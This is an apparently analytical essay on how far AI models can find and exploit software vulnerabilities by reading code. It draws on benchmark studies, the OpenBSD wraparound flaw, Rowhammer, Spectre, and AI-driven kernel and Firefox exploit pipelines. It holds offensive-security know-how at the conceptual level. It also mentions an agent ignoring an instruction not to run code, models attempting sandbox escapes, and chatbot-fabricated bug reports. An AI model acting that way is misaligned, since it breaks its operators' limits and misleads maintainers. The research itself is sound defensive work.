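Source code leaves out much less than the papers on the TEA laser did, because the program is made from it. A compiler translates the code into instructions, which the processor carries out according to fixed rules. Together, the code, the compiler and the hardware determine what the program will do with any input from any given starting state. If some input would make the program leak a password, that follows from the published code, just as the solution to a sudoku follows from the printed digits.

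Source code provides the strongest case for learning to hack by reading. Cho points out that the conditions for a vulnerability can be written as logical statements about a program's states, so finding an attack becomes a logic problem. Some tools already do this by translating a program into a set of constraints, leaving the input as an unknown, and looking for a value that satisfies them all. A reader may still lack a few of the necessary facts, such as undocumented hardware behaviour, but for an open-source program most of them are public.

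### Having the premises and drawing the conclusions

A model that could recite every line of a program might still not have worked out any of the code's implications that matter to an attacker, just as someone can own a sudoku for years without knowing its solution.

*Trusting the Tool* (2026), a study of how models audit code, describes a preliminary test in which a DeepSeek model predicted the output of short Python programs. When the model answered directly, it was right on 88% of one set of 50 tasks and 89% of another set of 85. When it reasoned step by step, its scores rose to 98% and 100%. It had the same programs both times, so the improvement came from working through the code.

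The researchers also checked 1,257 claims in the model's reasoning. All 337 claims about the program's fixed structure were correct. The errors were in claims about values that arise during a particular run, such as how many times a loop repeats. Of those claims, 3.0% were wrong on the first set and 0.4% on the second.

Those error rates are low, but real programs carry out millions of steps. If each step had a 0.4% chance of error and one error spoiled the result, a 1,000-step program would give the right result less than 2% of the time. That estimate is too pessimistic, because some of the model's errors did not make its final answer wrong, but it suggests why success on short programs might not carry over to long ones. A computer running the program makes practically no such errors.

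### What no procedure can decide

Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. This is now known as the halting problem. If such a checker existed, someone could write a program that runs the checker on its own code and then does the opposite, looping forever if the answer is "stops" and stopping if the answer is "loops", so the checker would be wrong about that program either way.

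Rice's theorem, from the 1950s, extends this to every question about a program's behaviour whose answer is yes for some programs and no for others. No procedure answers such a question correctly for all programs. One example is whether a program ever reveals a password. You can seal off any program so that it can't reveal anything itself, then add a last line that prints the password. The combined program reveals the password exactly when the original one stops, so a perfect leak detector would also solve the halting problem.

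The theorems rule out a method that is right about every program, but this is only a limited obstacle to an attacker, who needs just one flaw in one program. They also give no advantage to running a program over reading it, since a tester who has watched a program loop for a week still doesn't know whether it will stop tomorrow.

The theorems also assume unlimited memory, which no real machine has. A machine with finite memory has a finite number of possible states. If it gets no new input and returns to an earlier state, it will repeat itself forever, so one could in principle settle the question by waiting until it either stops or repeats. This removes the proof of impossibility, but the cost can still be enormous. One kilobyte of memory is 8,192 bits, each of which can be 0 or 1, so the number of possible settings is

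$$2^{8192} \approx 10^{2466}$$

The observable universe contains roughly $10^{80}$ atoms, and an ordinary phone has millions of kilobytes of memory.

These states don't all have to be checked individually, because a program usually reaches only a tiny fraction of them and a single argument can cover many at once. The figure measures the work brute force would take. Other methods often need far less, though no known method avoids the explosion in states for every program.

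The sceptic in the online dispute about guessing passwords made a similar argument from computational physics. The equation that governs the electrons in a crystal fits on one line, and any AI system can look it up. But solving it exactly for a piece of salt modelled with 28 electrons, on a coarse grid of ten points in each direction, would require about $10^{84}$ numbers just to store the state. Physicists therefore use approximations, and a fast one can get a basic electrical property wrong by a factor of two or more. A much more accurate one is still off by around 10% for some materials, and could take a supercomputer two years on a system of 1,000 electrons.

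Software is easier to analyze than crystals in some ways, although the argument is right that knowing the laws doesn't make their consequences easy to compute. Programmers divide code into parts that other people can understand, and they name each part after what it does. Following a single input through a program also usually takes little work. Covering all possible inputs takes much more, and although a defender would like to do it, an attacker can often skip it.

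### Ignoring detail and doubting assumptions

One way to handle the many possibilities is to ignore most of the detail. *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* (2026) defines static analysis as reasoning about code without executing it, and explains that the tools work on a simplified representation of the program. A common kind of static analysis labels all data from outsiders as suspect and tracks where it goes. It treats an input of 5 the same as an input of 5 million, so one analysis can cover both.

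The simplified version also includes behaviour that the real program never shows, which causes false alarms. For example, a tool may warn that suspect data reaches a sensitive function by a route that the program can't take. *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* (2026) adds that such tools depend on predefined rules and miss flaws that only a concrete input exposes, though they can cover routes that no test has tried.

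Experts also guess where an assumption might fail. A programmer may write code assuming that a certain number is never negative or that a list is never empty. An attacker looks for places where the code depends on such an assumption but doesn't enforce it. Carlini and colleagues used a version of this approach to direct Mythos Preview's searches, first having the model rate every file in a project from 1 to 5 for how likely it was to contain an interesting flaw. A file that only defined constants would get a 1, while one that processed raw data from the internet or checked users' identities might get a 5.

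### An impossible condition in OpenBSD

Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in the networking code of OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The flaw could let an outsider crash the machine. OpenBSD's developers have since fixed it.

The dangerous step could happen only if a number was both low enough to meet one condition and high enough to meet another. This was possible because computers store such numbers in a fixed amount of space, where they wrap around like the hours on a clock. A careful reader might well have dismissed the danger, since no number could meet both conditions in ordinary arithmetic. On a clock, two o'clock comes soon after noon, but six o'clock is equally far from noon in both directions, so it is hard to say whether it comes before or after. In the same way, the program's comparisons were reliable only for numbers fairly close together. Another part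 of the code should have guaranteed that they were close, but its check was incomplete. That gap seemed harmless on its own, and a reader could find the flaw only by connecting it with the way the numbers wrap around.

Anyone could have deduced this from the published code since 1998, but as far as is publicly known, nobody did. The case shows how much can be deduced from source code and how hard those deductions can be to find.

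Mythos Preview could run the program as well as read its code, so its discovery of the OpenBSD flaw doesn't show what it could do by reading alone. In a typical attempt, it read the code, identified a possible flaw and then ran the software to test for it. Carlini and colleagues made about a thousand attempts on OpenBSD, which cost less than $20,000 in total and produced several dozen other findings. The attempt that found this flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which attempt would find it.

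APNIC's *finding zero days with any model* (2026), an article by Niels Provos, describes a better test of reading that came about by accident. Provos pointed an agent based on Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 at flawed code that he had himself added to OpenBSD in 1998. His setup couldn't start OpenBSD, so the agent had to rely on static analysis. It identified the flaw but gave no proof. Provos later confirmed the flaw by running the code, using a stronger model and some guidance of his own. Only two values among 4.3 billion trigger the flaw, which helps explain why random testing had missed it. However, Provos chose this code because he already knew it contained a serious flaw.

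Two companies tested reading more systematically, without letting the models run anything. In Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026), five models each had eight tries at the flaw. When they received the whole file, none of the 40 tries gave a complete explanation. When they received only the flawed function, four tries mentioned every part of the explanation, though one of those concluded that the code was safe. The models noticed the incomplete check in 32 of the 40 tries. They recognised the wraparound, the more surprising part that makes the seemingly impossible condition possible, in only those four.

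Fort ran a similar test for the security company AISLE, described in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*. He gave eight mostly small models the relevant function and one try each. One model, GPT-OSS-120b, recovered the full reasoning, and another recovered part of it. GPT-OSS-120b uses only 5.1 billion of its parameters at a time, so a model doesn't have to be at the frontier to find the flaw once someone has narrowed the search to the right function.

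Each model also had only eight tries, compared with Anthropic's thousand. A model with a 1% chance of success per try would have about an 8% chance of succeeding at least once in eight tries, but would almost certainly succeed at least once in a thousand. A system that can only read code would then have difficulty telling which of its thousand answers were correct.

Fort's results on another flaw suggest that this is a serious problem. Six models each examined a flawed function from FreeBSD, a related operating system, three times and reported the flaw every time. They then examined the repaired version three times each and correctly judged it safe in only 6 of 18 tries, with three of the models never doing so. Their success on the original function is therefore weak evidence that they understood it, since a model that always reports a flaw will be right whenever there is one.

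Using several models can uncover more flaws than using one. *HoF-Bench* (2026) tested whether ten models could rediscover 95 real flaws from the vulnerable source code. With added context, all ten models found 21 of the flaws, some but not all found another 63, and none found the remaining 11. Without the context, the number that no model found rose to 16. However, AISLE's AI system had originally found all 95 flaws, so the test doesn't measure how well models find flaws that AI systems tend to miss.

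### Proving that a flaw is absent

Reading source code can sometimes establish things that no amount of testing could. Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a program does what a precise specification requires. The best-known example is seL4, an operating-system kernel that Gerwin Klein and colleagues verified in Australia in 2009. It had about 8,700 lines of C code and 600 lines of assembly language. The proof shows that the C code behaves as specified for every possible input, which rules out many common kinds of memory error.

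The kernel took about 2 person-years to write and the proof about 20, including work on reusable tools. The proof therefore covered fewer than 500 lines of C per person-year, and the Linux kernel has tens of millions of lines. AI systems couldn't write such proofs in 2009, so a proof like this may take far fewer person-years today.

The original proof assumed that the compiler, the assembly code, the start-up code and the hardware all worked correctly. Later work removed the need to trust the compiler on some processors. A proof also can't reveal that the specification permits something its designers would have wanted to forbid. An attacker who reads the proof therefore learns where not to look and which assumptions to test.

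The security researcher Dullien considers, in *Weird machines, exploitability, and provable unexploitability*, whether a program can be safe even after something has gone wrong, whereas verification normally aims to show that a program has no flaw. The programmer has in mind a machine with certain states and rules for moving between them. A bug puts the real computer into a state that has no counterpart in that design. The program's ordinary instructions keep operating on this meaningless state, and the attacker's inputs steer them in ways the programmer never planned. Dullien calls the result a "weird machine", and an exploit is a program that runs on it.

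Dullien compares two versions of a tiny server that stores up to 5,000 passwords, each of which unlocks a secret. A hypothetical attacker can pause the server once and flip any single bit in its main memory. One version keeps its records in a simple table, and Dullien proves that flipping a bit there gives the attacker no significant advantage. Someone without that ability could achieve anything the attacker does in at most 10,000 extra steps. The other version links its records with memory addresses to save time, which lets the attacker steal a secret by flipping one bit.

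Both versions are less than 70 lines long, and Dullien reached both conclusions by reasoning about the code. For complex software, he considers it extremely difficult to show that a flaw can't be exploited, and he lists cases in which much of the security community wrongly believed a flaw was unexploitable. Attackers also face difficulty, because nobody designed the weird machine or wrote a manual for it. Dullien describes the meaning of its instructions as "only empirically accessible", which suggests that attackers often have to learn it by trying things out.

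### Agents that may read but not run

*To Run or Not to Run* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) provides the cleanest comparison between reading code and running it, although the task was fixing bugs, not attacking software. Three agents worked on two sets of 100 bugs from real Python projects, and each bug came with a written description. In one condition, the agents could run code freely. In another, they were told not to run the project's tests, and their environment lacked the software that most of the tests needed.

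| Agent and model | First set: reading | First set: free to run | Second set: reading | Second set: free to run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.5 | 63% | 64% | 64% | 67% |
| Codex, GPT-5.2 | 74% | 73% | 73% | 75% |
| OpenCode, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 7% | 6% | 13% | 14% |

None of the differences is statistically significant. Across the two commercial agents, there were 21 cases in which only the agent that could run code succeeded and 16 in which only the agent limited to reading it did. Claude Code sometimes ran code despite the instruction not to, so the researchers repeated one of its tests with the commands blocked, and it scored 63% against 67%. With 100 bugs per test, the comparison could easily miss a real benefit of a few percentage points from running code.

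Running code helped so little partly because the agents chose poor tests. Between 81% and 100% of the commercial agents' failed fixes had passed the agents' own checks. The agents also had descriptions of the bugs, which made them easy to locate and which an attacker looking for an unknown flaw would not have. Even when they could only read the code, the agents edited the right file more than 95% of the time.

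*FuzzingBrain V2* (Sheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does a task much closer to hacking: it looks for flaws and produces inputs that trigger them. The researchers tested it on 40 flaws from the final of a US government competition in automated security, and it triggered 36. When they removed the tools that let its agents observe the program as it ran, it triggered 28, including only 1 of the 12 flaws they classed as hard, down from 9. The reduced system still appears to have used automated random testing, so an agent that could only read the source code might have done worse.

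In one of the hard cases, the agent's inputs never reached the flawed code, and it didn't realise this from reading. It found the problem with the tools after about 40 rounds and succeeded after 127. To trigger a deep flaw, an agent has to get many run-specific values right in sequence, and the DeepSeek model made all its errors in this kind of reasoning. Fixing a described bug often takes only a small, local change. This contrast probably explains much of the difference between the two studies.

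How much an agent gains from static analysis and from running the program also depends on how the agent is built. In *Program Analysis Guided LLM Agent for Proof-of-Concept Generation* (2026), guidance from each improved an agent's success at producing proofs of concept by almost the same amount.

Ziegler (2026), in *Mythos for Offensive Security*, compared reading source code with access to a live site, rather than with local testing. He used websites whose flaws could all be found from their source code, and a model passed only if it found a working way to exploit the flaw. Mythos Preview still did worse without the live site than without the source code. Ziegler gives no figures for this in his text, and the result suits his employer, XBOW, which sells tests of live sites. He also reports that losing the live site hurt other models even more, which suggests that models that are better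 at reading code need less interaction with their target.

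## Unknown unknowns

Anyone who reasons from source code relies on assumptions that aren't stated in the code, such as that memory will keep each bit as the program left it. In his proof about the two password servers, Dullien imagined an attacker who could violate that assumption once. Some real attackers can too, by using a physical effect that few people outside the memory industry knew about before 2014. Until then, someone could have read every published manual without learning of the effect or having any particular reason to ask about it.

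An unknown unknown is a fact that matters, that one lacks, and that one doesn't know one lacks. It differs from a known gap, such as not knowing which version of a program a hospital's server runs. An attacker with a known gap can put the question into words, then look for the answer or prepare for each likely one. In the notation of logic, if $Kp$ means that someone knows the fact $p$, then

$$\text{known gap: } \neg Kp \wedge K\neg Kp \qquad\qquad \text{unknown unknown: } \neg Kp \wedge \neg K\neg Kp$$

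Known and unknown unknowns are both facts a person lacks, but the person is aware of lacking only the known ones. Someone who is sure of a falsehood has an unknown unknown, because they lack the truth and think nothing is missing. Some idealised systems of logic assume that anyone who lacks a fact knows they lack it, which makes unknown unknowns impossible. Perfect recall wouldn't bring a machine any closer to that ideal, because recall only retrieves what the machine has read.

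### Why texts can't list what they omit

Readers can learn about some gaps in technical texts from the texts themselves. The standard for the C programming language lists about 200 situations in which it doesn't define what a program will do, and processor manuals mark certain settings as "reserved".

If a manual doesn't mention an effect, the effect may not exist, nobody may have noticed it, or the maker may have kept quiet about it. A reader can't tell which from the manual alone. A manual also can't list everything it omits, because any fact it listed would no longer be omitted. A reader can reasonably conclude that the manuals are incomplete, but not what is missing from them.

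Readers can sometimes infer facts that a text doesn't state. No document described the OpenBSD flaw that Mythos Preview found, but it followed from published code. Inference fails when nothing in the text implies the missing fact.

### Facts that were in no manual

Most computers use main memory called DRAM, which stores each bit as an electric charge in a cell. The charge leaks, so the computer restores it many times a second. In 2014 Yoongu Kim and colleagues, from Carnegie Mellon University and Intel, reported that reading one row of cells many times in quick succession could change bits in neighbouring rows before their charge was restored. This effect is now called Rowhammer. The researchers built their own test equipment and found errors in 110 of 129 memory modules from three manufacturers, including every module made in 2012 or 2013.

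Engineers already knew that tightly packed memory cells can disturb each other, so a well-informed reader might have suspected a problem like Rowhammer. But public documents didn't show which modules failed or how easily. Intel had filed patent applications about the effect in 2012, and these became public only around the time of the paper, so Rowhammer was an unknown unknown to outsiders but not to Intel. In 2015 Mark Seaborn and Dullien, both then at Google, showed that an ordinary program could use Rowhammer to take over a computer. Their attack didn't need a mistake in the operating system's source code, so no one could have discovered it by reading that code alone.

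Spectre and Meltdown, two processor flaws that became public in January 2018, are a more complicated case. To save time, modern processors predict which instructions will come next and start on them early. If a prediction is wrong, the processor discards the results, but the work leaves traces in the cache, a small store of recently used data. A program can detect those traces by measuring how long memory takes to respond. Both flaws let a program obtain secrets, such as passwords, that it has no permission to read.

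Jann Horn of Google reported the problem to the chipmakers in June 2017. Other researchers, including Paul Kocher and a team at Graz University of Technology, found one or both flaws independently. Horn says he started wondering about the discarded work while reading Intel's manuals for an unrelated purpose. The manuals described how processors work ahead, and researchers had for years been publishing ways to extract secrets from cache timing. Someone who knew both subjects knew enough to ask the same question, and several people asked it at about the same time, more than 20 years after the first affected processors went on sale.

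Reading didn't supply the answer, though. In July 2017 the researcher Anders Fogh described an idea very similar to Meltdown in a blog post that he titled "Negative Result", because his experiment hadn't worked. Meltdown also affected nearly all of Intel's recent processors but not AMD's, although both companies' chips run the same programs, because their internal designs differed in details that the manuals left out. A good reader could therefore have turned this unknown unknown into a known gap, but would then have needed to test some processors to fill it. An AI system that has read very widely may be fairly good at finding such gaps, since it should be good at connecting subjects that few people study together.

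### Documents that are wrong

Errors in a document can also mislead a reader. In 2019 Ying Dong and colleagues compared the affected versions listed in the US National Vulnerability Database with those in reports about the same flaws. Across more than 78,000 vulnerabilities from 20 years, only about 60% of the reports matched the database exactly. Some database entries left out vulnerable versions, and others included safe ones.

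A careful reader can at least learn from contradictions like these that something is wrong. In 2007, Lin Tan and colleagues built a tool to find contradictions between programmers' comments and the code beside them in four large programs, including Linux. It found 60. The researchers judged that the code was wrong in 33 of them and the comment in 27, so a reader who always trusted one over the other would often have been wrong.

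Comparing sources doesn't reveal an error they share. In 2018 Nick Peterson and Nemanja Mulasmajic found that the makers of several operating systems, including Windows, macOS and Linux, had all mishandled the same rare behaviour of Intel's processors. The CERT Coordination Center, which handles vulnerability reports, attributed this to how developers had interpreted Intel's documentation. Someone who learned the behaviour from the manual and then checked their understanding against Linux's code could easily have found that the two agreed. The misunderstanding also created a flaw in many systems at once, so a misleading manual can be very useful to the first attacker who notices the problem.

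### Reports of flaws that don't exist

A model can also be wrong about how much it knows. Daniel Stenberg is the lead developer of curl, a free program for transferring data that runs on billions of devices. Since early 2024, he has written about security reports that people produced with chatbots. One of the first combined details of several old flaws to describe a new one that didn't exist. Another, in 2025, referred to a function that curl doesn't contain. Each report looked professional, and a volunteer had to spend time finding out that it was nonsense.

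According to Lbath and colleagues, about 5% of the reports curl received in 2025 were confirmed. That figure includes reports that people wrote themselves, so it doesn't measure any model's error rate. Incentives also played a part, because the project paid for valid reports and charged nothing for invalid ones. A person with a 1-in-20 chance of being right still gained by sending a report. The project stopped paying in January 2026. Adam Kalai and colleagues argued in 2025 that tests give language models a similar incentive. If a right answer scores one point, and a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score zero, a guess with a 5% chance of being right scores higher on average than "I don't know".

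The best recent systems do much better than 5%, according to results that Lbath and colleagues collected:

| System | Date of result | Share of findings confirmed | Who confirmed them |
|---|---|---|---|
| RepoAudit | May 2025 | 94% | Software maintainers |
| XBOW | June 2025 | 72% of 886 | Companies that pay for reports |
| Mythos Preview | May 2026 | 90.6% of 1,752 | Independent security firms |
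| Aikido Attack | around May 2026 | 96% | A security firm |

In October 2026, 94.5% of DeepSeek V4 Pro's reports about one company's software proved true. The model is openly available. Stenberg also noticed the change, and in 2026 he described a high volume of high-quality reports, mostly of low or medium severity.

These rates are probably better than the typical user of AI would get, because developers with poor results have less reason to publish them. Some programmes also have people review the model's findings before the maintainer sees them. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026), which announces a scheme to help open-source projects, describes security engineers doing this review.

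The obvious way to correct this kind of overconfidence is to run software. A system that can only read has to rely on its own judgement, which can be poor. Models in Fort's test, for example, kept reporting a FreeBSD flaw after it had been fixed.

A high confirmation rate also doesn't show how many flaws a system missed. Lbath and colleagues measured correctness this way partly because the flaws that a system overlooks in real software are unknown. If an agent sends ten correct reports and then declares the program safe, a defender who believes it may be in more danger than one who receives ten wrong reports.

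### Searching for what nobody wrote down

Reading a manual doesn't show what it leaves out, but a search can find some of the gaps. In 2017 the researcher Christopher Domas looked for processor instructions missing from the manuals. An instruction on x86 processors can be up to 15 bytes long, which allows about $2^{120} \approx 10^{36}$ combinations, far too many to try. His program used the processor's response to each attempt to skip most of them, and got through the rest in about a day. It found undocumented instructions in chips from several makers. Domas could search without knowing what was missing because he knew how to recognise an instruction that shouldn't have been there.

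OpenAI applied the same principle to the Linux kernel on a much larger scale. *A thousand fewer paths to root* (OpenAI, November 2026) describes a system in which "scout" and "analyst" agents look for flaws, and later stages validate them, assess whether an attacker could exploit them and write fixes. In one run, the system validated 948 vulnerabilities that let someone with limited access to a machine gain full control of it. The run cost $1.2 million, which *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws* (Kovacs, 2026) calculates as roughly $1,280 per vulnerability. *OpenAI's New Cyber Model Found Ways to Attack Nearly 1,000 Linux Flaws* (Slashdot, 2026), which quotes a report by Axios, says the system identified 1,724 flaws in total and that people reviewed the findings before sending them to Linux's developers.

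A third of these flaws were already under public discussion, according to Fadilpašić's *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel* (2026). If that means a third of the 948, about 630 were new, at a cost of around $1,900 each. The Hacker News' *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber After AI Helps Find 81 Firefox Flaws* (2026) reports that the same model, GPT-6 Cyber, also found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in Firefox.

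The flaws found in Linux are strong evidence against treating unknown unknowns as a firm limit. Linux's code has been public for decades, and many skilled people have examined it. It still contained flaws that no document mentioned, and a search found hundreds of them for less than the cost of employing a small team of specialists for a few years. Many of the flaws Mythos Preview found were ten or twenty years old, according to Anthropic. Lbath and colleagues found that, where the age of the code is known, people reported severe flaws at least ten years old 6 to 11 times as often in July to October 2026 as in 2025.

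Two searches together can even give a rough idea of how much both have missed. Biologists use a version of this method to estimate how many fish are in a lake. When Wang and colleagues set two models to look for zero-days in the same projects, GPT-4.1 found 7 and GPT-5 found 22, with 4 in common. GPT-5 therefore found 4/7 of the flaws that GPT-4.1 had found. If it found the same share of all the flaws, the total would be

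$$\frac{7 \times 22}{4} \approx 39$$

The two models found 25 different flaws between them, which would leave about 14 undiscovered. The true number is probably higher, because the estimate is based on every flaw being equally easy to find, but both models are likely to notice the obvious ones. The estimate also leaves out any flaw that neither model could have recognised.

### New flaws and new kinds of flaw

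A sceptic can reply that these searches mostly find new examples of known classes of flaw. The flaws in a class share a kind of mistake, such as writing past the end of the memory set aside for some data. Linux's developers knew that such mistakes happen and that some probably remained in their code, but they didn't know where. Knowing the class turns an unknown unknown into a known gap, so the search only has to find where the flaw is. Before 2014, nobody could have directed a search at Rowhammer without already suspecting that it existed.

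Several finds from 2026 fit this description. In April, researchers disclosed a Linux flaw called Copy Fail, which an AI tool had found in about an hour. Dirty Frag followed in May, and daily.dev's *Copy Fail and Dirty Frag* puts both in the same class as Dirty Pipe, a flaw from 2022. All three involve the copies of files that Linux keeps in memory. Techzine, an IT news site, reports that Copy Fail led to the discovery of Dirty Frag, and that another variant, Fragnesia, appeared soon after organisations had dealt with the earlier ones. Another Linux flaw from the same period was unrelated to this family, but it did not necessarily belong to a new class.

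*Getting LLMs drunk to find remote Linux kernel OOB writes* describes a team of agents that found more than 20 catalogued vulnerabilities. It highlights two that an attacker could trigger over a network without logging in. In both, one part of the code filled most of a block of memory, and the next part added more data without checking how much room was left. Programmers have known about missing size checks for about half a century.

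The public catalogue of vulnerabilities supports the same conclusion, but less clearly than it first appears. Lbath and colleagues found that published vulnerabilities rose in every class in 2026, as one would expect if AI systems were finding more of the usual mistakes. However, whoever writes a record generally picks the class from an existing list, so a new kind of flaw may be filed under an old label for years. MITRE added specific entries for Spectre-like flaws to its list of weakness types only in 2024.

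According to OpenAI, at least 10 of the techniques GPT-6 Cyber used on Linux were previously unknown. Mythos Preview also succeeded on ExploitBench with a plan that experts had dismissed. Both results count against the idea that models only repeat what they have read, but neither shows that a model can discover something like Rowhammer. The new techniques are ways of exploiting a flaw, and an attacker can exploit a familiar mistake in an unfamiliar way. The total of 948 flaws doesn't show this either, because the flaws are grouped by what an attacker gains from them, and many kinds of mistake can give the same result.

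Most attackers hardly need new classes of vulnerability while the known classes keep supplying new flaws. TechSpot (2026) reports that the number of catalogued vulnerabilities fixed in each Linux release has risen to nearly 2,000, after several years at about 500. The supply may not last. Earlier studies that Lbath and colleagues cite found no clear depletion in mature software, but did find a decline in OpenBSD after years of audits. If defenders eventually clear out the familiar mistakes, a system that could find new classes would have a much bigger advantage over one that couldn't. A new class may also affect a great many machines at once, as Spectre did.

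Whether a search can find a new class of flaw depends partly on how it tests for success. A tool that detects memory errors would miss Spectre, which doesn't cause any. OpenAI's system tried to gain administrator-level access. Success by that test doesn't depend on the kind of mistake involved, so the system could in principle find a flaw from a class that nobody has named. It would still need a machine on which the flaw occurs. Some test machines are software simulations whose memory never malfunctions, so a search on one of them could not find Rowhammer.

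## Why attacks have to be tested

Even an attacker with complete and accurate documents will misread some of them. The steps of an attack usually depend on one another, so one mistake, even a small one, is often enough to stop the attack.

### Small errors over twenty steps

Suppose an attack has twenty steps, and someone working from documents has a 95% chance of getting each one right. (Both numbers are invented.) If the errors are independent, so that a mistake in one step doesn't make a mistake in another any more or less likely, the chance that the whole plan works is

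$$0.95^{20} \approx 0.36$$

Now suppose the attacker can check each step straight away and gets one more try at any step that fails. A step then fails for good only if both tries go wrong, and the chance that the plan works becomes

$$(1 - 0.05^2)^{20} = 0.9975^{20} \approx 0.95$$

The improvement in this case comes entirely from finding out which step went wrong and trying it again, since the attacker's documents are no better. If the attacker could see only whether the entire plan had worked, reaching the same 95% would take up to seven complete tries, or 140 steps, compared with at most 40 when each step is checked.

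Both results depend heavily on the assumption that errors are independent. The 36% for the untested plan is too low if the steps share a source of error. For example, if all twenty steps rest on one belief about which version of a program the target runs, they will tend to be right or wrong together, and the plan could work as often as 95% of the time. The 95% for the checked plan is too high if people repeat their mistakes. They probably won't repeat a typing error on the second try, but they probably will repeat a mistake that comes from misunderstanding the manual.

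| Share of wrong steps that a retry would repeat | Chance that the checked plan works |
|---|---|
| None | 95% |
| Half | 59% |
| All | 36% |

### When another try repeats the mistake

*Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (García-Carrasco, Sanchis and colleagues, 2026) found that agents do repeat their mistakes. The study tested small models that run on a single graphics card on ten tasks from CyberGym, in which an agent is given a description of a flaw in a program and has to use that flaw to crash it. The agents had the source code but, in nine of the ten tasks, no copy of the program to run. They sent each input to a server, which ran the program on it and returned the result. Each run lasted up to two hours, with no limit on the number of inputs.

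Of the 340 runs that submitted anything, 48.5% succeeded with their first input. When the first input failed, the second worked 14.8% of the time, and each later input worked about 3% of the time. If every input had an independent 48.5% chance of working, 86% of the runs would have succeeded within three tries, but only 65% succeeded in any number of tries.

This decline is partly a selection effect, because the easy tasks drop out after the first input. But the logs also show agents getting stuck. In one run, on an old flaw in an image-processing program, the agent submitted 243 different inputs that all contained the same mistake at the start of the file. The program rejected every one before reaching the flawed code. The agent had understood the flaw, but the server's response was the same as if it hadn't, so the response didn't show where the problem was. Another agent made the same mistake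 27 times, then examined its file, noticed the error and succeeded on the 28th try. Thirteen of the 36 runs on this flaw never got the start of the file right, and all 13 failed. Of the other 23, 15 succeeded.

In almost every run that García-Carrasco and colleagues examined, including the failures, the agent had correctly identified, by reading the code, the flawed function and its missing check. Attempts then failed because of a detail in the input, much as in the twenty-step example. Testing rescued only some of them, because a result of "no crash" doesn't show which step was wrong. Tools for watching the program run can show this, as they did in Sheng and colleagues' tests.

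Larger models also fail on the same problems each time. When Pu and colleagues ran their stronger agent repeatedly on 100 Linux flaws, the number it had succeeded on at least once rose from 56 to 64 and then stopped rising. If each attempt had had an independent 56% chance of success, that number would have passed 90 by the third run.

Faster models get more done before time runs out, which can matter as much as better reasoning. García-Carrasco and colleagues tested one model in its full form and in a compressed form that writes nearly twice as fast. On the harder tasks, the compressed form succeeded in 8 of 12 runs and the full form in 4. Two of the extra successes would have taken more than two hours at the slower speed. But the compressed form did worse on the easier tasks, and the two forms did equally well overall.

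### How Mythos Preview checked its guesses

Carlini and colleagues put a program and its source code on an isolated machine with no internet connection, asked Mythos Preview to find a vulnerability, and let it work. In a typical run, the model read some code, guessed where a flaw might be, ran the program to check the guess, and repeated this as needed. It could add instructions that recorded what the program was doing, or pause the program with a debugger. It then either reported that it had found nothing or supplied a proof of concept with instructions for reproducing the problem. Because the machine was offline, all the information it used came from its training, the files it was given and its own experiments.

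These experiments were informative because an automatic check could judge many of them. AddressSanitizer, a free tool, adds instructions to a program that make it stop and report an error when it misuses memory. A mistaken argument that a flaw exists can persuade a human reader or another model, but it won't trigger the tool. Anthropic sent Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, 112 memory flaws that the earlier model Opus 4.6 had found and the tool had confirmed, and all of them were real.

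Such a check matters most when real finds are rare. Suppose that one run in a thousand finds a serious flaw and 5% of the others wrongly report one. An expert who spent a day on each report would need ten working weeks to get through about 50 false ones and the one true one. An automatic check could sort them in minutes. The roughly thousand runs on OpenBSD averaged under $20 each, but the search would no longer be cheap if people had to read a thousand reports afterwards.

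Carlini and colleagues also ran Mythos Preview several hundred times on FFmpeg, a program that many video services rely on, for about $10,000. These runs revealed several flaws, including one that had been exploitable in principle for 16 years. Security researchers had tested FFmpeg with random video files for much of that time, but none of their tools had triggered that flaw. Random testing gets the same immediate feedback from the program, so the difference must lie in how Mythos Preview chose what to try.

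AddressSanitizer doesn't show whether a flaw is useful to an attacker. Carlini and colleagues thought the old FFmpeg flaw would be hard to exploit. Mythos Preview found a memory flaw in software that keeps cloud customers' systems apart, but failed to build a working exploit for it. To filter out trivial findings, the team asked a second copy of the model whether each report was real and interesting, then had people review the most severe ones. The human experts gave exactly the same severity rating as the model in 89% of the 198 reports they reviewed.

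Mozilla has tried both reading and testing on its own code. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* reports that in early experiments, models such as GPT-4 and Sonnet 3.5 looked for flaws by reading the code and raised too many false alarms to be practical. Agents that could write and run test cases found real flaws and dropped the suspected ones they couldn't reproduce. In April 2026 Mozilla released fixes for 423 security bugs, compared with 20 to 30 a month in 2025. Mythos Preview had found at least 271 of the 423. Mozilla notes that the models had also improved a great deal in the meantime, so testing doesn't account for all of the increase.

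Mozilla's logs also contain many failed attempts by the models to break out of the browser's sandbox. Outside researchers had escaped in earlier years using one kind of route, and Mozilla had redesigned that part of Firefox in response. The models repeatedly tried the same kind of route, and the new design stopped them. An attacker who relied on those researchers' reports and had no browser to test the escape on would not have learned that it no longer worked until the attack.

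A test also has to measure the right thing. In Lin and colleagues' study of bug fixing, most of the failed fixes had passed tests that the agents chose themselves. Checking whether a program crashes is much harder to get wrong.

### Six Firefox releases

Epoch AI has run the closest thing to a test of the whole claim about public knowledge. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes the test, in which GLM 5.3 had public information and its own copy of Firefox to experiment on, but no access to anyone else's computer. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM 5.3 in August 2026 as an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download it.

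The experiment exploited the "patch gap", the time between when a fix is published and when it reaches users' machines. Firefox is open source, and Mozilla adds security fixes to the public code before it releases the version that contains them. It labels them as ordinary improvements, according to KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026), a German news article on the study. For each version of Firefox, the model received the browser, some simple tools and whatever was public on that version's release day. The researchers first told it to look for fixes that had not yet reached users. After that the model worked without help, so it had to recognise which changes concerned security and decide which flaws to use.

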